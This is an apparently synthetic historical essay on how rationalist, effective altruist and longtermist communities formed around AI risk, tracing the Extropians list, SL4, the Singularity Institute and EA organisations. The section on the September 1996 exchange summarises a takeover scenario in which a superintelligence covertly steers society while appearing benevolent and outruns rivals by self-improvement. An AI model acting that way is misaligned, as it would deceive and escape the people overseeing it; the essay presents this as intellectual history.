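# Rationalist and Longtermist Communities as Informal Networks Around AI

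## Who the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are

Rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are overlapping communities that formed on blogs and around universities in the 2000s and 2010s. Many participants live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and others cluster around elite universities in the United States and Britain. They disagree about a great deal, but many of them concluded that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity well before most governments or companies took the idea seriously. They donated money, chose careers and wrote extensively in response. Many of the early people in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent harm from AI, came from these communities, as did much of the field's early funding.

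Nobody can formally join these communities or be expelled from them. An organisation can fire an employee, a conference can reject an applicant and moderators can ban a forum user, but none of this removes a person from "the rationalists" or from effective altruism (EA). A commenter on *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, an essay on the movement's main forum, wrote that "EA doesn't have a membership policy". Participants still recognise one another and hold each other to fairly definite standards of argument.

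Outsiders credit them with considerable power. In November 2026, Puel (2026) presented EA to French readers in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. That same month, Williams (2026) complained in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had grown too close to AI companies. Shultz (2026) objected in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the stock-market listing of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had enriched staff who are effective altruists, openly or otherwise. Williams and Shultz are writing polemics and have reason to make their target look large, but it is still odd that a movement without members attracts this kind of attention.

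### What each community wants

The rationalist community formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex (now Astral Codex Ten). Its members aim to think better, by which they mean holding true beliefs and choosing actions that achieve their goals. They use probability theory, treating a belief as a degree of confidence that should rise or fall with the evidence. They also draw on psychologists' work on cognitive biases, the systematic errors people make in judgement. Most of them are keen on data, and their name has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes, who trusted reason over the senses.

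Effective altruism, which took its name around 2011, asks how to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. Its introductory text, quoted in Dahlgren's *On my relation to effective altruism*, describes both a research field that looks for the most pressing problems and a "practical community" that acts on the findings. Someone can therefore use the research for years without meeting anyone in the community. The movement starts from moral impartiality, so a stranger's suffering on another continent counts as much as a neighbour's, and many effective altruists extend the same concern to animals. Its main causes include global health, farmed-animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival.

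Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It developed largely inside EA and extends EA's impartial concern for people who live far away to people who do not exist yet. The word also refers to the circle of donors, researchers and charity officials who act on this view. Longtermists mostly use EA's conferences and forum, so the two groups differ more in their beliefs than in the people they associate with.

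A person can belong to one circle and avoid another. Oliver Habryka was running LessWrong, the rationalists' central website, when he answered a 2021 forum question, *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?* The movement seemed to him too eager for prestige and power. He wrote that making effective altruism part of his identity had made him anxious and risk-averse, and that he had spent at least two years distancing himself from it.

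A donor may be the opposite case. Someone who gives a tenth of each salary to malaria charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell is practising EA in its simplest form, and may never have read LessWrong or formed a view about AI. Someone close to this type replied to *You can just leave EA*, a forum post by a disillusioned former insider. The respondent identifies with EA because they are committed to finding the best ways to help others. They enjoy the forum's discussions of global development and suppose that disputes among people focused on AI are more fraught.

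AI companies employ some people who share these communities' beliefs and others who don't. One Anthropic employee, commenting on the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do. The commenter thinks the company is vastly more EA-flavoured than almost any other large firm, but vastly less so than actual EA organisations. Other engineers may work on the same safety problems simply because they want software to be reliable.

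Some people attend effective altruist or rationalist meetups but don't publicly identify as either. A newcomer who had followed these ideas for about a year said at their first in-person meetup that they would "never call myself an EA or rationalist publicly". The newcomer agreed with many of the core principles but, according to a comment under *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, avoided the labels because outsiders who hear "effective altruist" picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in technology or finance, and never get as far as the principles.

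### Why many of them rank AI so high

Longtermists give special weight to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. They argue that if people matter equally whenever they live, and if the future could contain far more people than are alive today, then slightly raising the chance of that future may do more good than providing a large, certain benefit now.

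Suppose a donor has $10 million. If mosquito nets save one life for every $5,000 spent, the money would save 2,000 people. Suppose that spending it on a research project instead would lower the chance of human extinction this century by one in ten million. Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so if we count only the 8 billion people now living, the project is worth 800 lives, fewer than the nets would save. But about 130 million babies are born each year. If that continues for a thousand years, another 130 billion people will live, and a one-in-ten-million chance of securing their existence is worth 13,000 lives, far more than the nets would save. Longtermists often consider spans much longer than a thousand years, which makes the difference even larger.

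The main objection concerns the one in ten million. Nobody measured it, and nobody could. Had the donor guessed one in a hundred million, the total would fall to 1,380 lives and the nets would be the better purchase again. No experiment can tell those two guesses apart, yet the whole decision hangs on them, and a large enough imagined future will rescue almost any guess, however small. The project might even have the wrong sign, for instance if research meant to make AI safer also helps companies build powerful systems sooner. (Some philosophers also deny that failing to bring people into existence is a loss to anyone. That is a separate dispute.)

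This objection is serious for anyone who argues from minute probabilities, but it has less force against people who think the danger is large and near, as many in these communities do. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in ten from AI and one in a thousand from nuclear war, while stressing that such figures are rough. If the risk from AI is that large, a $10 million project could plausibly achieve a larger reduction. Reducing the probability by one in a million would be equivalent to saving 8,000 people alive today, four times as many as the nets save, without counting future generations. The argument then no longer needs longtermism, though the probability is still a guess.

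Whether someone worries about AI therefore depends a good deal on their beliefs about the technology. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls a summary of the hypotheses that his team at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to EA, set out to examine from 2019: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Roughly, very capable systems may arrive before long, improve quickly once they do, transform the world and, by default, do it great harm. Anyone who accepts all four has reason to worry about AI, whatever they think about future generations, while a devoted longtermist who doubts the first or the last may work on pandemics instead. For this reason, some participants who recruit for AI safety argue for talking about existential risk directly and saying less about EA or longtermism.

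### Experts without the usual credentials

Two ideas from social science help explain how a group can have influence without membership. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its participants may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes problems in their field, standards for what counts as knowledge, and a policy project.

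Haas also explained how such a network gains influence. Officials who face a technical problem and cannot estimate its consequences need specialists to interpret the data. Those specialists get to frame the question, and often to say which policies are worth discussing. If they then take posts in government departments and international bodies, their outlook becomes part of how those institutions work. The studies in the special issue traced versions of this process in nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer, though Haas cautioned that the distribution of power among states still limits what experts can achieve.

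The rationalists and effective altruists working on AI fit the definition rather well in their shared beliefs. They have a common moral outlook and a causal account in which very capable systems act against their makers' intentions. They value explicit probabilities and reasoning that others can criticise, and they want to prevent an AI catastrophe. They fit the criterion of "recognised expertise" less well. Many of the people who first wrote at length about AI risk did so on blogs, without the doctorate and laboratory of an atmospheric chemist who advised on ozone. Some participants have since become machine-learning researchers with ordinary credentials, but others still ask officials to treat them as experts when much of academia has never done so.

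The concept can partly accommodate this. Haas did not require members to be natural scientists, and *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) criticised later scholars for studying little else. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) applied the idea to AI researchers and campaigners at large and found that they qualified. Drawing on Cross, Belfield listed conditions under which such a community persuades: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the community's members can reach decision-makers, the field has respected data and suits existing institutions, the policy process is at an early or technocratic stage, and the community is more credible and more united than its rivals. But Belfield's "AI community" included thousands of engineers protesting against military contracts. The much smaller and stranger circles described here do not automatically share its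 standing, and credibility is the condition most in doubt for them.

### Many centres and no head

Haas's idea deals with authority. The anthropologist Luther Gerlach, who studied social movements with Virginia Hine in the late 1960s, is a more useful guide to organisation. They found that the typical movement had a structure, but not a bureaucratic one. *The Structure of Social Movements* (Gerlach, 2001) describes a movement as many groups that split, merge and die, with several leaders or centres of influence, often in competition, and no chain of command. Friendships, marriages, overlapping participation, travelling speakers, large gatherings and common reading tie the groups together, as do shared opponents and a shared outlook. The core ideas of that outlook are loose enough for everyone to accept, though people quarrel over what they imply.

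Gerlach observed that settling with such a movement is close to impossible because no one can make a decision that binds the rest. The leaders of a protest can agree to end it but cannot stop someone else from starting another. Effective altruism likewise has no one who could commit it to an agreement with a government over AI. The Anthropic employee quoted earlier pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to the company also comes from people associated with EA. Some effective altruists build frontier AI systems while others campaign to halt them, and both can cite the same principles.

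The model fits less well where money is concerned. *You can just leave EA* says that a "core community" decides what effective altruism means because it provides the materials, controls the money and sets the trends, even for local groups that think of themselves as independent. Its author worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, before leaving the movement to campaign with PauseAI, which wants AI development halted. The author is disappointed, and admits to having fought for a different EA and lost, but the mechanism is plausible. The leaders Gerlach describes have to keep winning followers by inspiring them, whereas a funder who pays for much of a field can steer it without inspiring anybody or giving orders.

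### "Adjacent"

Gerlach noticed that groups in a loose network can disown a part that fails. Individuals in these communities do something similar when they call themselves "EA-adjacent" or "rationalist-adjacent", meaning that they take part but do not accept the label. The habit is common enough that insiders joke about it. One April Fools' Day, the EA Forum team, all employees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, posted *It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now* and explained that they were "not really members of the EA community".

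The word became more popular after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud, had been an avowed effective altruist and one of the movement's largest donors. *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* attributes the evasiveness to the shock of that episode, but its commenters offered other explanations. One had felt let down by EA's leaders well before FTX, and compared using the label to telling someone who has only met Mormons that you are a Christian, which is true but misleading. Another thought that people who declare support for any team lose their standing as neutral judges. A third admitted being unable to tell principled disagreement from worry about status and future jobs. A fourth said that many people in EA jobs in Britain already avoided the label before 2020. These commenters all still read the forum,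 so their accounts show the range of motives but are weak evidence of how common each one is.

Whether someone at the edge of these communities counts as a member matters more when that person runs an AI company. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* that she did not identify with the terminology of effective altruism and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". A post about Anthropic's candour noted that she is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of EA's best-known philanthropies, and that her brother Dario, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign a pledge, promoted by the movement, to give away part of his income. Its author accepted that the Amodeis may call themselves what they like, but thought it dishonest to suggest that the company's ties to EA were weak. Daniela Amodei later compared herself to someone who overlaps with a political ideology in some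 ways but has no political affiliation.

That fairly describes many people around AI safety, which makes them hard to count. Amodei would not show up in a survey of people who identify as effective altruists, but she would be near the centre of a map of friendships, past employers and donations.

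## The earlier technology communities they came from

In the 1990s, the network centred on an email discussion list run by the Extropians, a small and mostly libertarian group who expected technology to end ageing and scarcity and eventually transform the human species. Nick Bostrom, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later did much to shape the debate about AI and existential risk, all discussed superhuman machines there. Many of their messages survive, so readers can check some of the popular stories about who influenced whom.

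### The Extropians

Two graduate students, Max More and Tom Morrow, published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. More recalled in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that they had no money, and that this was not the best way to start an organisation.

Both were transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. According to Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The principles of his own version included "boundless expansion", "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", a free-market term for order that nobody plans. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society". Giulio Prisco, a long-time member, wrote in an article reprinted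 in Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* that the early Extropians were trying to escape both death and taxes.

The institute held conferences, but Bostrom thinks its mailing list probably mattered more. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or more than forty a day. Bostrom, who took part, says the quality varied a great deal but the best exchanges were ahead of anything in print.

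The surviving archive of the Extropians list begins in 1996. Before then, the list admitted only paying members, who were forbidden to copy messages to anyone else, and nobody archived the early messages. When Yudkowsky (1999) learned this from an older member, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Because of this gap, stories about what the Extropians thought of first in the early 1990s rest largely on memory.

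### Several circles on one list

Groups devoted to life extension, space colonies or freezing the dead had existed since the 1970s, but Bostrom writes that they were often isolated from one another. The Extropians gave them a common place to talk. The media historian Fred Turner calls such places "network forums" in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), a study of Stewart Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog* and the ventures that followed it. These are publications, meetings and online systems where members of separate communities exchange ideas and lend each other standing. The members develop a shared vocabulary, make new acquaintances and eventually form a new community.

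Email made this easy. A cryptographer could answer a post from an economist they had never met the same afternoon, and anyone could forward an argument to another list. In September 2000, Yudkowsky asked a correspondent on one list about continuing their discussion on a second list, or else forwarding the message to that list, the Extropians and Hanson. New lists could also recruit from old ones. In January 1998, the programmer Wei Dai announced to the Extropians his "everything-list", for people interested in the idea that all possible universes exist.

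Six people who posted to the Extropians list show how far the overlaps reached.

| Person | Other circles | What they did later |
|---|---|---|
| Hal Finney | Cypherpunks, cryonics | Received the first Bitcoin transaction |
| Nick Szabo | Cypherpunks | Proposed "bit gold", a forerunner of Bitcoin |
| Wei Dai | Cypherpunks, everything-list, SL4 | Developed a decision theory on LessWrong |
| Robin Hanson | Prediction markets | Started the blog Overcoming Bias |
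| Nick Bostrom | World Transhumanist Association | Founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | SL4, nanotechnology meetings | Co-founded the Singularity Institute |

The cypherpunks were programmers who wanted strong encryption to protect people from governments and companies. Finney helped develop PGP, an early encryption program, and Wei Dai's posts to the Cypherpunks list go back to 1994. In November 1998 Dai proposed a digital currency called b-money, which the Bitcoin white paper later cited. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, b-money was discussed on the Cypherpunks list. The Extropians included the same people, but the documented connection to Bitcoin is through the cypherpunks. Prisco suspects that Bitcoin's unidentified inventor also read the Extropians list, but offers no evidence.

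Cryonics is the practice of freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine will revive them. More later ran Alcor, one of the two main cryonics providers. When Alcor froze Finney in August 2014, More announced it to the list.

Eric Drexler brought nanotechnology to these communities. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) argued that tiny machines could one day assemble objects atom by atom, and could also produce vast arsenals. That same year he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Like the Singularity Institute fourteen years later, it was a small organisation devoted to the safe arrival of a technology that nobody had built. Yudkowsky also had direct contact with Foresight, and hurried out a new version of his AI design, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, for one of its gatherings in May 2000.

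Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted a respectable organization that was open to transhumanists of any politics and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier gatherings. By 2005 the association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries. Max More and other Extropians helped write its founding FAQ, and the Singularity Institute sponsored its conferences in 2004 and 2005.

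### An argument from September 1996

Hanson had remarked on the list that the police would hunt down an advanced AI if it misbehaved. Bostrom (1996) replied in *Thinking about the future* on 3 September 1996, from a London School of Economics address. He asked readers to suppose that the AI was actively malicious. If it were only moderately clever and sat in a laboratory, he wrote, someone would switch it off. If it ran a banking system, it could do great economic damage, but it would hardly threaten total destruction unless people gave it something like the American nuclear arsenal.

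Transhumanists, however, usually meant a machine perhaps a million times faster than a human brain, with a correspondingly large memory. Bostrom thought such a machine might steer a whole society through suggestions that each seemed reasonable, while appearing decent and concerned for everyone's welfare. If only one existed and it was malicious, he thought it more likely than not that it could annihilate humanity within decades.

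Hanson (1996) answered within a few hours. He granted the point for a single hostile superintelligence but thought that situation unlikely, because any one AI would probably not be far ahead of the others, so they could police each other. Another participant, Forste (1996), had no doubt that a superintelligence could manipulate people in the way Bostrom described.

The next morning, a further reply (1996) challenged Hanson's premise. Once an AI became clever enough, it might think of a radical improvement to its own design. That would make it cleverer, so it would find the next improvement sooner, and so on, until it was far ahead of its rivals.

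The 1996 exchange already contains most of the later dispute. Rival systems and ordinary institutions can check a bad AI if progress is gradual and widely shared, but not if one system can improve itself very quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over the same question at length in 2008. Both sides in 1996 left some of their assumptions unexamined. Bostrom stipulated malice, whereas the later case for alarm supposes only that the machine has different goals and people are in its way. Hanson assumed that AIs policing one another would protect humans in the process.

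The Extropians did not invent these ideas. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and in 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the "technological singularity", the point at which self-improving machines would transform the world faster than people could follow. Muehlhauser (2012), a later director of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of early thinking about AI risk that includes a 1959 passage by Good on whether such machines would bring utopia or exterminate the human race, and on the importance of giving them the aim of serving people. The Extropians contributed a mailing list where a few dozen people argued about these ideas in public for years.

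### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky was 19 when he grew impatient with the talk. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a new mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He called the Extropians list its parent, as much as anything was, and listed three complaints about it: too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many bad posts. The new list banned debate about ethics and about whether a given future was desirable. Anyone who wanted those subjects could go back to the Extropians. (The charter says the list opened on "Sunday, March 11th", and later chronologies repeat the month. But 11 March 1999 was a Thursday, and the message announcing the list, sent on 5 April, promised it for 11 April.)

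A second list, SL4, followed. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", from Yudkowsky's scale of how startling people find future technologies; he thought most people could not reason coherently about ideas several levels above what they were used to. SL4 began in 2000, not in 2001 as some accounts say. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, and the list's archive contains a message from Greg A (2000), sent on 2 April, in reply to one posted on 12 March. The March message passed on a *Washington Post* report that Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, feared that robots, nanotechnology and genetic engineering could cause "something like extinction".

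On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its stated mission was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It spent part of its first years developing a programming language called Flare, which it abandoned in 2003. Relations with the older circle stayed good enough for the Extropy Institute to lend SL4 its server for an online chat in February 2002. In the announcement, Yudkowsky (2002) contrasted SL4, which had moderators and a fixed topic, with a "free speech" list.

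These lists passed on several habits as well as a subject. One was writing very long posts. When Hanson and others debated Vinge's singularity in 1998, each contributor was limited to 1,500 words. Yudkowsky then published *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, a web page that went through the other contributors' objections at far greater length. Another habit was using prediction markets, in which people trade bets on future events and the price serves as a probability. Hanson promoted them among the Extropians as "idea futures". The former list administrator who wrote *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) met Finney through a project of that name, and later worked with Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind.

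Participants also cared little about credentials. Yudkowsky had no degree and was barely 17 when he wrote his first essay on the Singularity, yet economists and philosophers argued with him as an equal. However, under his charter for the list, newcomers without resources had to prove that they could reason, spell and stay on topic, while standards would be relaxed for "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because the list had plenty of brains but very little money. In the winter of 2005–06, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel led a drive that matched up to $100,000 in donations to the institute.

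### How Yudkowsky came to fear AI

By early 2000 Yudkowsky already accepted that a superhuman AI might kill everyone, and he wanted to build one soon. On the Extropians list, a participant called den Otter opposed him, because he thought any superhuman "Power" other than oneself was an unacceptable threat. Den Otter (1999) argued that a rational person would delay the Singularity at almost any cost until he could upgrade his own mind. Den Otter also wanted a spacecraft so he could escape the danger, perhaps to Mars. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could save themselves separately.

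One of Yudkowsky's two reasons for going ahead with AI was that people would sooner or later either wreck the planet or meet something smarter than themselves. In a message den Otter (2000) quoted, Yudkowsky conceded "a significant chance that AIs will indeed wipe us out", but thought that facing this risk sooner left less time for something else to wipe out humanity first. Yudkowsky (2000) answered "That's good enough for me!" when den Otter proposed assuming a 50% chance that AI would cause extinction.

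The other reason was his philosophical view that, with enough superintelligence, he and another list member "would have arrived at the same truth" whatever ideas they had started with. If superintelligent minds converge on what is right, the first one's starting goals hardly matter. In August 1999 he wrote that he did not care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, because the first superintelligences would know better than he did. He also trusted the motives of the AI he had designed on paper more than those of any human.

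Yudkowsky later gave up that second belief. A passage in the March 2000 exchange with den Otter sets out two possibilities. Either all minds drift towards the same ultimate goal and nobody can do anything about it, or they don't, and it should be possible to build a mind that simply carries out the instructions it starts with. According to the institute's timeline, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. His estimate of what such a machine could do was already about as high as it could go, but he had lost his reason for thinking that it would use its power well. The outcome now depended on whether its builders chose the right goals.

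After the change, he still supported building AI. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to design a system whose goals would stay benevolent as it improved itself, and his institute intended to build one. He later came to his present view that anyone who builds superintelligence by current methods will kill everybody.

Others from the same lists never made this turn. In October 2000 Yudkowsky reported that the AI developer Ben Goertzel expected a friendly AI to grow smarter slowly, inside an ordinary human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the rise would be very fast, or at least that it made sense to design for that case, but failed. In a 2010 blog post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel rejected the claim that advanced AI without a proof of safety would very probably end the human race. Max More had doubted in the 1998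 debate that human-level AI would immediately become superhuman. He also devised a "Proactionary Principle" to oppose the precautionary one.

More, his wife Natasha Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg debated Yudkowsky online in January 2026. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer firmly sides with the optimists, More argued that everyone alive is already dying of old age and that AI could help. The optimists preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near-certainty. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Vita-More observed that the four were not aligned, even though they were good people who had known each other for decades.

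### The "TESCREAL" argument

Some critics think these quarrels matter less than what the participants have in common. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The modern form of cosmism is largely Goertzel's. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres argued that the seven form a single bundle of ideologies that descends from the early twentieth-century eugenics movement and drives the race to build general AI. They say the bundle inherited the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and combines the promise of a technological paradise with the threat of an apocalypse.

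In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) rely on the same argument to explain why AI safety research pays so little attention to racism. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, yet only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it a central topic. Direct harm to society came up in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers.

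Some of that gap comes from the method. The classifier had to put each paper in a single category, and the definition of "ethics" included discrimination while the definition of "safety" did not, so a paper mainly about racial bias would count as ethics whoever wrote it. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision. Safety papers hardly mention race even in passing, which is still striking, but counting abstracts cannot show that the neglect comes from eugenics. Researchers who study catastrophes or prefer automated tests might neglect race for other reasons.

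In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan accepts part of Torres's argument. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, who regards delaying AI as deadly, disagree about nearly everything, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats share assumptions in the same way, and an outsider would need to understand "liberal democracy" to follow their disputes. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one item in the acronym as accepting them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan adds that the alarming thought experiments Torres cites are common in academic ethics, and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on them.

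The surviving evidence is much stronger for some parts of the bundle than for others. The link from the Extropians through SL4 to the Singularity Institute is about as certain as a link in intellectual history can be, because the founder of SL4 and the Institute himself named the Extropians as their origin. The link to the rationalists is nearly as well supported. Wei Dai posted about decision theory on his everything-list in 2002, published an influential decision theory of his own on LessWrong in 2009, and wrote to the old list in 2010 to recommend LessWrong.

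Longtermism also has documented roots in transhumanism. Bostrom published his founding paper on existential risk in 2002 in a journal that the World Transhumanist Association had started. Torres told Mindplex that existential risk originally meant anything that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. Torres's description is looser than Bostrom's formal definition, which was close to today's, but the paper did count a permanent failure to reach posthumanity as one kind of existential catastrophe.

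Gebru and Torres also have a point about paradise and apocalypse, since in his messages of 2000 Yudkowsky treated the danger of AI as a reason to hurry. By 2026, though, he wanted to halt the work and More wanted to continue it, so coming from the same communities is a poor guide to what someone now thinks should be done about AI.

The link to eugenics is real but weaker. In his history of transhumanism, Bostrom counts the biologist Julian Huxley among its forerunners for using the word in 1957. He introduces Huxley as UNESCO's first director-general but doesn't mention that he was a prominent eugenicist and later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Bostrom also condemns the American programmes that forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people, and the Extropians, as libertarians, did not want the state to decide who should reproduce. But crude beliefs about race and intelligence did appear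 on their mailing list. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for a message from the mid-1990s that called black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. The message is evidence of what he wrote and what the list would tolerate, but it does not establish that the case for AI risk, which Good had outlined by 1959, rests on eugenic premises.

Effective altruism has the weakest connection to these earlier communities. Its founders drew mainly on moral philosophers such as Peter Singer and on a separate effort to find out which charities work. Bostrom's history places Singer in academic ethics, outside the transhumanist groups. The founders already had their own reasons for wanting to do good before many of them became interested in AI.

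## How separate circles joined into one network

The network took its present shape between about 2005 and 2017, as three circles merged. They were bloggers who wrote about human reasoning, philosophers in Oxford, and a few people in New York who wanted to know which charities worked. The New York group at first had no particular interest in AI.

### Where the circles began

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-run prospects, including the risk of extinction. In November 2006 Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog affiliated with the institute. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists 21 early contributors, including Bostrom, Hanson, Yudkowsky and Finney, who had all posted to the Extropians list. Other contributors included economists such as Justin Wolfers, who studied prediction markets, and several Oxford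 philosophers. The blog and the institute therefore shared members almost from the start.

Yudkowsky published most of the Sequences, his essays on reasoning, on Overcoming Bias. According to LessWrong's own history, bad reasoning on SL4 had exasperated him, and he later found that he could not make enough progress on AI safety alone, so he decided to teach others to think well enough to help. In February 2009 he used the essays to start LessWrong, a site where other people could post and vote, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

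GiveWell began when some colleagues in finance looked for good places to donate and found that charities often had no useful data. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, took up the research full time in 2007, with money from the rest of the group.

In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord worked out that the Fred Hollows Foundation could cure a person of blindness for about £24. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he calculated that if he earned a professor's salary and kept living like a student, he could pay for about 42,000 cures in his lifetime, at a total of roughly £1 million. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with Bernadette Young and William MacAskill, another philosopher. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice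 and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. Ord was also connected to the institute's circle, having written a paper with Bostrom in 2006.

Both groups wanted to hire staff, so they needed a charity to employ them. Seventeen people voted on the charity's name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism* dates the vote to 5 December 2011. The founders planned to use the name only for paperwork, and MacAskill thought "effective altruism" was too abstract to catch on. But the community had settled on that term by February 2013, according to a note in *A Name for a Movement?*, a blog post by the early effective altruist Jeff Kaufman.

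Kaufman later found that Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" on Overcoming Bias in 2007. The SL4 wiki had a page called "EffectiveAltruism" even earlier, in January 2003. The Oxford group seems to have arrived at the phrase independently, by combining lists of adjectives and nouns, and Yudkowsky has declined the credit. But the wiki page already compared donations by how much good they did, and concluded that working towards the Singularity did more good than giving to an AIDS charity. Effective altruists had much the same argument with one another a decade later.

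| Founded | Institution | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Singularity Institute | Renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 |
| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Closed in April 2024 |
| 2006 | Overcoming Bias | Hanson's own blog since 2009 |
| 2007 | GiveWell, New York | Moved to the Bay Area by 2013; still evaluates charities |
| 2009 | LessWrong | Declined after 2013, relaunched in 2017 |
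| 2009 | Giving What We Can, Oxford | Still collects giving pledges |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours, Oxford | Made AI its main focus in 2025 |
| 2011 | Centre for Effective Altruism, Oxford | Runs the EA Forum and the main conferences |
| 2012 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), Berkeley | Teaches reasoning in workshops |
| 2013 | Slate Star Codex | Became Astral Codex Ten in 2021 |
| 2014 | Open Philanthropy | Independent of GiveWell since 2017; renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025 |
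| 2021 | Lightcone Infrastructure, Berkeley | Runs LessWrong |

### Conferences and donors

Some future colleagues first met on Felificia, an online forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by how much well-being they produce. Its users included Ord, MacAskill, Bankman-Fried and Carl Shulman, an early contributor to Overcoming Bias.

The Singularity Institute held its first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006 and its last in San Francisco in 2012. These conferences put Yudkowsky and Bostrom on the same programme as Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and let people with unusual theories about AI meet wealthy people. Thiel gave the institute more than $1 million, according to *Rational Magic* (2023), a New Atlantis article on the rationalists and their defectors.

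GiveWell's founders came into contact with the AI circle through a disagreement. In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong, explaining that he would not recommend giving money to the Singularity Institute because he was unconvinced by its arguments about AI and unimpressed by the organisation itself. Yudkowsky disagreed with much of the critique but wrote that it had "a warm place in my heart" as only the second informed attempt at criticism, after Hanson's.

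A year later, in the summer of 2013, both sides attended the first Effective Altruism Summit, where some 60 people spent a week in a house in California. Leverage Research, a small research group with money from Thiel, hosted it. Peter Singer, Thiel, Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to work on existential risk, gave the keynote talks. Staff came from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, CFAR and MIRI.

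The following week, Muehlhauser (2013), who was then running MIRI, listed poverty, "meta" work that supports the movement itself, the far future and animal suffering, roughly in order of size, in *Four focus areas of effective altruism*. He left out environmentalism, although the environmental movement was far larger than all four together. One of his reasons was that the groups on his list had influenced each other and had explicitly considered one another's causes.

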